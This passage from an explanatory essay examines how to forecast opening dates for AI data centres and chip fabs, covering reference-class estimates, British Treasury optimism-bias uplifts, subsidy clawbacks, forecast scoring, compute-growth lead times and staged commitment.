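Political priority doesn't yet justify forecasting an earlier date. In October 2026 the British Chancellor, John Healey, offered strategically important data centres priority access to the grid, which may help. But Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reports little sign of faster progress in the zones. South Oxfordshire, where Culham became the first zone in January 2025, granted one relevant planning permission that year, compared with five in 2024 and eight in 2023. North Tyneside's permissions rose from four to ten, but many of those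 projects were under way before the area became a zone.

These numbers are small, they count permissions rather than measure speed, and the zones are still new. A forecaster therefore has no measured benefit to put into the formula, though the numbers don't show that the policy has failed. Loughton also had political attention from Keir Starmer, then prime minister, who had cited it in connection with the country's AI strategy, but in March 2026 the land was still being used as a scaffolding yard.

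A claim that the project is unique doesn't justify forecasting an earlier date either. Every project is unique in some way, and an unusual feature can cause delay as easily as prevent it. If the planners say their cooling system is unlike any other, it makes sense to ask how long other companies took to get a new cooling system working.

### Updating as time passes

Suppose it is now July 2029, month 30, and the site hasn't opened. The forecaster must discard the outcomes in which it would have opened by now and recalculate the median from those that remain. At approval, 62% of the distribution lay beyond month 30. Half of that 62% lies beyond month 41, so the new median is month 41, which is 11 months away. Subtracting 30 from the original median of 34 would wrongly give four months, because that median still counts the discarded outcomes.

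| Unfinished at month | New P50 | Further wait at P50 | New P80 | Chance it never opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 34 months | 48 | 20% |
| 24 | 37 | 13 months | 50 | 24% |
| 30 | 41 | 11 months | 54 | 29% |
| 36 | 46 | 10 months | 58 | 36% |
| 48 | 57 | 9 months | 69 | 56% |

The expected date keeps moving later, even though nobody has made a mistake and nothing new has gone wrong. After two years the expected further wait is 13 months, and after four years it is still 9 months. An official who says "about another year" every year may therefore be giving an accurate forecast each time.

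The P50 and P80 columns assume that the site eventually opens. The last column shows how that assumption becomes less safe the longer the site stays unfinished. At approval, the project had a 20% chance of never opening and a 50% chance of opening after month 30 (80% × 62%). If it is still unfinished at month 30, the chance that it will never open is 20/(20 + 50), or 29%. The 29% applies to a forecaster who knows only that the site is unfinished, and one who can see a completed building with cooling equipment on the roof should put the risk much lower.

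Evidence from the site is usually more informative than the time elapsed. Suppose builders break ground only in month 18, six months before the promised date. If construction times follow the American record for large projects, the chance of finishing in six months is about 1%. A forecaster who knew only that the site was unfinished at month 18 would put it at 14%. A large site can open its first building before the rest is complete, so 1% is probably too low, but the true figure is likely much closer to 1% than to 14%.

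This kind of check already casts doubt on many British dates. SynMax's *UK data center delays are coming* reports that developers had not broken ground on over 40% of the British projects due by the end of 2027. At one of them, a 40 MW expansion near Glasgow due in May 2027, nobody had cleared the land. The average British project is only 22 MW, so some of these sites might be quick to build. But forecasters can easily verify whether a developer has broken ground, and a site where that hasn't happened gives them a reason to revise the date long before the developer does.

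### Which results depend on the assumptions

The median and the spread are both uncertain. The table shows the chance of opening within 24 months, and the P80 in months, for other plausible values, before any allowance for cancellation:

| Median | Spread 0.3 | Spread 0.4 | Spread 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 months | 30%, P80 36 | 35%, P80 39 | 38%, P80 43 |
| 34 months | 12%, P80 44 | 19%, P80 48 | 24%, P80 52 |
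| 40 months | 4%, P80 51 | 10%, P80 56 | 15%, P80 61 |

In all nine cases, the site is more likely to miss the promised date than to meet it, and its P80 is at least a year later than that date. The exact numbers are much less certain, since the chance of meeting the date ranges from 4% to 38% and the P80 varies by two years. It would be reasonable to tell a minister that the site has roughly a one in five chance of meeting the date, but the estimates aren't precise enough to distinguish 15% from 19%.

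A wider spread makes the project more likely to meet the promised date, but it also makes the P80 later. The promised 24 months is shorter than the median, so the project can meet it only by being unusually fast, and a wider spread makes both unusually fast and unusually slow results more likely. A forecaster who widens the range out of caution will therefore seem more optimistic about the promised date.

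A forecaster can include doubt about the median in the spread. If the median might easily be 20% too high or too low, the combined spread is √(0.4² + 0.2²), or 0.45. The chance of meeting the date becomes 22% and the P80 about 50 months, so the forecast hardly changes. Doubt about which class the project belongs to matters far more, as the 60-month grid median showed.

The distribution is least reliable at its far end. A lognormal curve with a spread of 0.4 puts only 3% of finished projects beyond six years. If the true distribution has a fat tail, more projects will take that long, and a few dozen sites are too few to show whether it does. The P50 and P80 are usable for planning, but a P95 calculated from this curve would imply more certainty than the records support.

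Allowing for a 20% chance of cancellation, the median time for such projects would have to be about 21 months for the government to have an even chance of meeting its date. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give 22 months for the United Arab Emirates, the fastest of their ten countries.

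## How governments and forecasters can correct for optimism

A British official appraising that fictional data centre could not simply accept the promised 24 months. Since 2003 the Treasury has required departments to adjust major projects for optimism, and HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives default percentages for doing so. (The Green Book is the government's manual for judging spending proposals.)

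| Project type | Added to cost | Added to time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2–24% | 1–4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 4–51% | 2–39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3–44% | 1–20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6–66% | 3–25% |
| Equipment and development | 10–200% | 10–54% |

Officials start from the upper figure and move towards the lower one as they deal with the causes of past overruns. The guidance calls the upper figure an "upper bound", but it is roughly the average overrun of past projects, not a worst case or a P80. Those overruns were measured from the outline business case, so an estimate made earlier may need a larger adjustment.

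The figures come from Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002). The engineering consultancy studied 50 public projects from the previous twenty years, so there were few of each type, and a single project greatly affected the cost figure for equipment. The consultants also adjusted figures using their judgement. Standard civil engineering projects had taken 34% longer than planned, but they recommended allowing for 20%. For non-standard projects, they raised the figure from 15% to 25%.

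The time figures cover only the design and construction work. If that work starts two years late and then takes as long as planned, the project counts as having no overrun. For a data centre that spends years waiting for a grid connection, the table therefore leaves out what may be the longest delay.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the edition now in force, still requires departments to adjust for optimism. They should base the adjustment on their own past forecast errors, but may use the default percentages if they have no record of those errors. Few departments can have much of a record with AI data centres, so many will presumably use the defaults, which are based on projects from the 1980s and 1990s.

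### Which row fits an AI data centre

The guidance classes "high technology facilities" as non-standard buildings and treats equipment as a separate project. Suppose a site costs £1 billion, of which £250 million is for the building and its power and cooling, and £750 million is for servers. The budget depends heavily on how officials classify it:

| Classification | Budget after the uplift |
|---|---|
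| Everything as a standard building | £1.24 billion |
| Everything as a non-standard building | £1.51 billion |
| Non-standard building, with servers at the upper equipment figure | £2.63 billion |
| Non-standard building, with servers at the lower equipment figure | £1.20 billion |

The third row follows the guidance most literally and is the least believable. The equipment category combines manufactured goods with software development, and a server with a quoted price is very unlikely to triple in cost. The fourth row is more sensible once a supplier has made a firm offer. The literal reading gives an even less believable result for a fab, because tools make up most of its cost. A £10 billion fab with £7 billion of tools would need a budget of £25.5 billion.

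The schedule estimate is less sensitive to how the project is classified. The promised 24 months becomes 25 for a standard building, 33 for a non-standard one and 37 for equipment. The 33-month figure is close to the 34-month British estimate used in the worked forecast, but this is partly coincidence because the two estimates cover different parts of a project.

Larger datasets now exist. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* includes schedules for 112 buildings, measured from the decision to build. Their average delay was 32%, close to the Treasury's 39%, but the median was only 5% and the P80 was 68%. The average therefore doesn't show that at least half the buildings were nearly on time while a minority were very late. For 36 British IT projects, the median delay was 51% and the P80 was 140%. If a public AI cluster needs new software to give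 researchers access, the building could therefore be ready long before the software.

Compulsory uplifts also apply only to the government's own appraisals. The Loughton site was a private company's project, so no Treasury rule required anyone to adjust its opening date before politicians cited it.

### Whether uplifts have worked

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared Mott MacDonald's projects with 39 large British transport projects approved after the rule took effect. The average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5%.

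Much of that improvement comes simply from setting larger budgets. If projects cost 38% more than planners expect, and planners start adding 38% to every budget, the average overrun falls to zero even though no project has become cheaper. The adjustment is still useful because ministers can then base their decisions on realistic costs.

The two groups also have different baselines. Mott MacDonald measured most overruns from early business cases, while Park used budgets from after the design was complete, when estimates are better anyway. Mott MacDonald's own data suggest how much this could matter. Its privately financed projects, measured from the final business case, overran by only 1% on average before the uplifts existed. (Those contracts also passed risks to private companies, so the later baseline can't be the whole explanation.)

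Park's British budgets were P50s, meaning each project should have had an even chance of staying within budget, and 24 of the 39 did. With even chances, 24 or more would do so about one time in ten, so the budgets were about right or slightly generous. The worst project still overran by 176%. The transport department applied the method only to costs at the time, so Park's results are no evidence that time uplifts work.

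The Department for Transport reached a similar conclusion about rail. Estimates that included uplifts and contingencies rose by only 7% on average as projects advanced. But the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, describes over-optimism as a persistent problem even though Treasury guidance covers it.

An expert panel on British transport appraisal makes a different criticism in its *Transport Appraisal Review*, calling estimates of optimism bias "of little value unless they accurately differentiate between projects". That is fair when ministers are choosing between two similar sites, because applying the same uplift to both doesn't change their ranking. It is less persuasive when a finance ministry has to decide how much money to set aside for ten sites, because it can use an average uplift for that.

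### How planners can defeat an uplift

Planners who know that officials will raise their estimates can submit lower ones. They can also spend the reserve just because it is available. This may have happened in Park's American comparison group. Those projects had P70 budgets, which should be enough 70% of the time, so the median project should have finished with money left over. Instead, it finished exactly on budget. Managers may have spent the reserves unnecessarily, or the reserves may have been too small.

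In Britain, HM Treasury tells departments that they should not normally give contingency money to the project itself, because the government insures itself across all its spending. Similarly, Norway's parliament usually approves a ceiling near the P85 cost estimate, while the agency in charge has to manage to the P50. A ministry could do the same with schedules, holding its contractor to January 2029 while telling electricity planners and future users to prepare for 2031.

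Planners can more subtly undermine an uplift by listing risks and claiming to have removed them. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) shows how planners deduct a prevented risk from the uplift. A £100 million project starts with a 66% uplift, or £66 million. Planners spend £10 million to prevent a risk that would cost £30 million, then deduct the full £30 million from the uplift. This leaves a cost of £110 million and a contingency of £36 million.

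This deducts too much unless the £30 million loss was certain. The uplift is an average, so a risk with a 50% chance of happening accounts for only about £15 million of it, and the contingency should still be £51 million. Planners who listed three such risks could eliminate the uplift entirely while removing only about two-thirds of the expected overrun. Under the older guidance, someone independent should verify any reduction. Edinburgh's tram, whose promoter cut the uplift from 44% to 24%, shows why this check is needed.

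### Why deliberate error needs a different remedy

In an interview with Jakobsen and Mortensen (2026), *For lidt ”skin in the game” i offentlige megaprojekter*, Flyvbjerg thinks most large public projects are flawed from the start, so even a skilled team inherits a business case that nobody could deliver.

Optimism and deliberate misrepresentation bias estimates in the same direction, so their effects add up. Flyvbjerg finds that honest optimists often want to improve once someone points out their bias. They can compare their plan with past projects, or imagine that it has already failed and work out why. People who slanted the figures on purpose tend to get angry instead. His example is the bridge and tunnel between Denmark and Sweden, whose backers, he says, wanted to publish only the analyses that showed a profit.

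Flyvbjerg had written that the outside view has little potential where political bias is the main problem. Kahneman told Park that it does help in such cases, because it is based directly on past results, as long as an independent body does the checking. They disagree less than it seems, since Kahneman's condition already takes control of the forecast away from the promoter. Park sides with Kahneman, but the British data can't show who is right, because nobody knows which of the original estimates were dishonest.

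Better statistics won't change the behaviour of a minister who gains from announcing an early date and will have left office by the time it passes. Flyvbjerg complains that public decision-makers have too little personally at stake and that a four-year electoral term is very short for a megaproject. The remedy is to ensure that people who announce false dates face consequences.

### Making a false date costly

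Publishing a baseline for each site is the easiest step. When a government announces a site, it can record the planned opening date, the capacity, the milestone that counts as "open" and the power source in one public document, then add every later change with a reason. This prevents anyone from quietly moving a date, but it won't deter someone from setting an optimistic date if they expect to leave their job before it arrives.

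Independent review has more force if the finance ministry can withhold funding until the reviewers are satisfied, because a determined minister can easily ignore a warning. Norway requires outside experts to examine its largest projects before the cabinet chooses a concept, and again before parliament votes on the budget. *Managing Megaprojects*, a discussion paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, describes how Norway and Britain created special institutions for this kind of review. Flyvbjerg prefers Hong Kong's system, which puts the reviewers near the centre of government, where they have prestige. He thinks frequent reorganisation has weakened Britain's system.

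Governments can also withhold subsidies until a company reaches agreed milestones. Paying when customers receive chips or computing time, rather than when construction starts, rewards the company for what the public wants. But late payment costs the company money. If it borrows at 8%, a subsidy of €1 billion paid in three years is worth only €794 million to it today, so a government would have to offer €1.26 billion to match €1 billion paid now. Small companies may be unable to borrow that much.

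The American CHIPS Act of 2022 has strong terms on delays, at least on paper. It tells the Commerce Department to set target dates for starting and completing each major project, and to recover the award in steps, up to the full amount, if the company misses them. The department can waive this clawback if the causes were beyond the company's control. It also pays in instalments as companies reach milestones in construction, production and sales.

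A government can easily drop such terms, as the US did with Intel. In August 2025, six months after Intel postponed its Ohio fab, which has the longest delay of any discussed here, the government exchanged the remaining grants for a stake of about 10% in the company. The new deal removed the project milestones, gave Intel $5.7 billion sooner than planned and cancelled the clawback on the $2.2 billion it already had. The government may have had good reasons, since Intel was in financial trouble and is the only American-owned maker of leading-edge processors, but a clawback is a weak threat against a company that the government needs to keep in business.

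Performance terms worked better in Wisconsin. In 2017 the state offered the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn up to $2.85 billion in tax credits for a display factory that was supposed to create 13,000 jobs. Foxconn built far less than promised, and in 2021 the state cut the maximum to $80 million. The local authorities did worse because they had already spent heavily on land, roads and water, but they were lucky that Microsoft later chose the area for a large AI data centre.

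Private investors with money at risk have a reason to check the forecast before they invest and to sue if it misled them. Flyvbjerg names Australia as one of the first countries where forecasters faced lawsuits. The engineering firm AECOM paid about A$280 million in 2015 to settle claims over its traffic forecasts for a Brisbane toll tunnel. Private investors in the European gigafactories also carry the construction risk, but that protects taxpayers only if governments don't guarantee the loans or promise to buy computing time whether or not anyone needs it.

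### Forecasts that someone can score

Outside forecasters can keep a record that exposes unrealistic dates, even though they can't withhold a subsidy. Each question should be specific enough that people who disagree about the forecast would still agree on the outcome. "Will Europe's gigafactories be late?" is too vague. A better question is "By September 30, 2028, will at least one site chosen under the EU's July 2026 call be running users' work on at least 25,000 advanced chips?" The date comes from the timetable officials published at the launch, and 25,000 chips is the minimum for the first phase. Forecasters should also say in advance whose announcement will decide the answer and how they will treat a winning bidder that moves to another site.

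The forecaster keeps the first promised date in the record even after the official date changes. Cancelled projects also stay in the record and count as "not open" on every date. The forecaster shouldn't close a question early just because a minister has announced a project's cancellation, since cancelled projects can be revived, as the British exascale machine was.

A single date says little about uncertainty, so it is better to give a chance for each of several dates. The simplest way to score them is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated chance and the outcome (1 if the site is open by then, 0 if not), averaged over the dates. Lower is better. Take the fictional British data centre, with chances of being open by the end of 2028, 2029, 2030 and 2031:

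| Forecast | Chances | Score if it opens in 2028 | Score if it opens in mid-2030 | Score if developers cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry: on time | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Sceptic: never | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reference class | 15%, 45%, 64%, 74% | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

If the site opens in mid-2030, for example, the reference-class forecast scores (0.15² + 0.45² + 0.36² + 0.26²)/4, or 0.11. The sceptic scores exactly as badly as the ministry, so the rule penalises too much pessimism as well as too little. A forecaster also gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If the forecaster left cancelled projects out of the record, it would lose the ministry's worst scores and the sceptic's best ones.

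One project can't show which forecaster is better, and even twenty may not be enough. If a forecaster correctly gives each of twenty independent projects an 80% chance of success, between 13 and 19 will usually succeed. Projects that share a grid or a customer provide less evidence than the same number of independent projects.

Most public forecasts of AI infrastructure have not yet resolved. FutureSearch's question about Thinking Machines Lab's 1 GW is well specified but runs until the end of 2028. Sightline's forecast for 2026 resolves on December 31.

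### Late clusters and forecasts of AI progress

If a laboratory's computing power grows 2.2 times a year, a one-year delay leaves it with 45% of what it had planned to have by that date. Forecasters who expect more computing to produce better models should therefore care about construction. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that such delays would grow as clusters grew, because each increase in scale brings in a slower kind of work:

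| Main constraint | Laboratory's investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

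Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to lead times. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing in mid-2025. If that grew 2.2 times a year, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but with growing lead times it would take until about 2035.

The size of the slowdown depends on an assumption about investors. Going from $15 billion to a trillion is less than two tenfold increases, which would add under two years if the delay occurred only once. The five-year forecast assumes that delays accumulate because investors wait to see the returns from one stage before they pay for the next. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Each 2.2-fold step adds about a third of a year to the lead time, so five steps take an extra 0.34, 0.68, 1.03, 1.37 and 1.71 years, or 5.1 in total. Epoch AI also mentions a delay of eight months per tenfold increase, and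 four months as a plausible lower figure, which would put the trillion-dollar cluster in about 2034 and 2032 respectively.

Later construction allows a rough check. OpenAI's $15 billion would have grown to about $46 billion by November 2026 on the old trend, but to only about $34 billion with accumulating delays. Stargate Abilene, which had hardly started in mid-2025, had an estimated 824 MW of server power by then. At typical prices, that capacity is worth about $28 billion without the buildings. Added to the original $15 billion, it brings the total to $43 billion before counting any other new site.

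That is closer to the old trend than to the slowdown, although the value estimates are rough and some older chips may no longer be in use. Investors also haven't waited, although Epoch AI expected them to. Developers were working on seven American Stargate sites while only one was running, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion for 2026. This doesn't refute the argument, because the longest lead times apply at scales that no laboratory has reached, but the evidence doesn't yet justify subtracting five years from any forecast.

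Construction delays also take time to affect AI models. Epoch AI expected laboratories to keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by diverting chips from other work. A forecaster should therefore account for a late cluster in the estimate of available compute, rather than simply push back the next model's date by the same number of months.

### The cost of too much caution

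A forecaster who has read about enough late projects may start adding years to everything, and that has costs too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the strongest case for speed. Their model of a 100 MW American data centre compares a delay with other setbacks:

| Change | Loss over the site's life |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
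| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

At full capacity such a site earns nearly $200 million a month, and a delay postpones that income. The researchers conclude that governments should speed up permits and grid connections before spending money on cheaper electricity or tax cuts. The exact figures deserve some caution because the first six months of delay cost $353 million and the next six only $190 million, which looks like a side effect of how the model handles time.

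Their ranking of countries is also sensitive to the dates. A one-year delay would move the United States from second place to fifth, and finishing a year earlier would move India from fifth to second. Since the researchers have only low to moderate confidence in most of their timelines, the order of the countries in between is quite uncertain.

The model describes a large company that can sell all its computing. A public cluster for universities doesn't earn $200 million a month, and a site without customers loses more money than one that opens late. By the model's figures, a shortcut that saves a year is worth about 5.5% of the site's value, so it isn't worth taking if it raises the chance of losing the whole project by more than about five percentage points.

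Overcorrection can also distort the choice between projects. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries made this argument about "massive contingency allowances" in TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017). An AI site that officials classify as equipment would look far more expensive than an office building with the same true risk.

Electricity planners face the choice most directly. Suppose a utility can spend $1 billion now on a connection for a 1 GW site, or wait a year for firmer evidence that the site will go ahead. Waiting costs the site about $5.5 billion if it does open, scaling up the Carnegie researchers' estimate. Building now wastes the $1 billion if it doesn't. If the chance of opening is *p*, building now is better when:

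*p* × 5.5 > (1 − *p*) × 1

This holds whenever *p* is above 15%. A utility that demanded near-certainty would therefore be far too cautious about a serious project, though it would be right to ignore most of the Texas queue. If the site were worth only a tenth as much to its users, the threshold would rise to 65%. The possibility that another customer might use the connection later would lower the threshold.

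The calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses, but the data centre's owner gets the benefit of speed, while households may pay for an unused substation. A developer that is confident in its date can solve this by guaranteeing the cost of the connection. In Texas, the security for the joint study is $50 million for a 1 GW site, which would cover only 5% of the $1 billion in this example.

### Committing in stages

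Governments don't have to choose between believing the date and rejecting it. The Green Book recommends real options analysis for uncertain projects that are hard to reverse. This means designing a project so that later decisions can wait for better information, and counting that flexibility as a benefit. For a 1 GW site whose power might arrive on time or three years late, the stages could be:

| Commitment | Made when | If power is late | If power is early |
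|---|---|---|---|
| Land, permits and grid application | Now | Little money is idle | The site is ready to build |
| Grid works and a 200 MW building | The utility commits to a month | The building waits | Chips can go in sooner |
| Chips for 200 MW | Power is about six months away | The buyer orders newer chips | The buyer uses a reserved delivery slot |
| The other 800 MW | Users keep the first building busy | Expansion waits | Construction starts at once |

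The order works because the slow parts are relatively cheap. At rough current prices, the whole site would cost about $45 billion, including $34 billion for servers. The grid works and the first building would cost about $3 billion, or 7% of the total. If power is three years late, that $3 billion sits idle. If the government had bought all the servers at the start, they would have lost about $22 billion in value by then, assuming computing per dollar doubles every two years.

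Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes roughly six months, and a shortage can make it take much longer. Reserving a delivery slot costs money, but usually far less than owning chips without the electricity to run them.

A country also gains experience from its first building. Flyvbjerg told Jakobsen and Mortensen that he had advised Denmark's regions to build one of their new "super-hospitals" and learn from it before starting the next, but they didn't. He also criticises what he calls the Danish disease, the habit of inventing everything at home instead of learning from others. He sees data centres as modules that companies should build repeatedly, so a country planning only two or three would do better to copy a design that others have already built many times.

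Stages can slow a project down if each one needs a new political decision. In the Carnegie model, a three-month pause costs a 100 MW site $178 million, so four pauses would cancel out much of the benefit. It is better to agree in advance on the evidence each stage requires and release the money as soon as that evidence is available. Private partners also need to know that later stages will be funded if they meet the conditions. They have little reason to prepare for a second phase without an agreed budget, like that of the European gigafactories.
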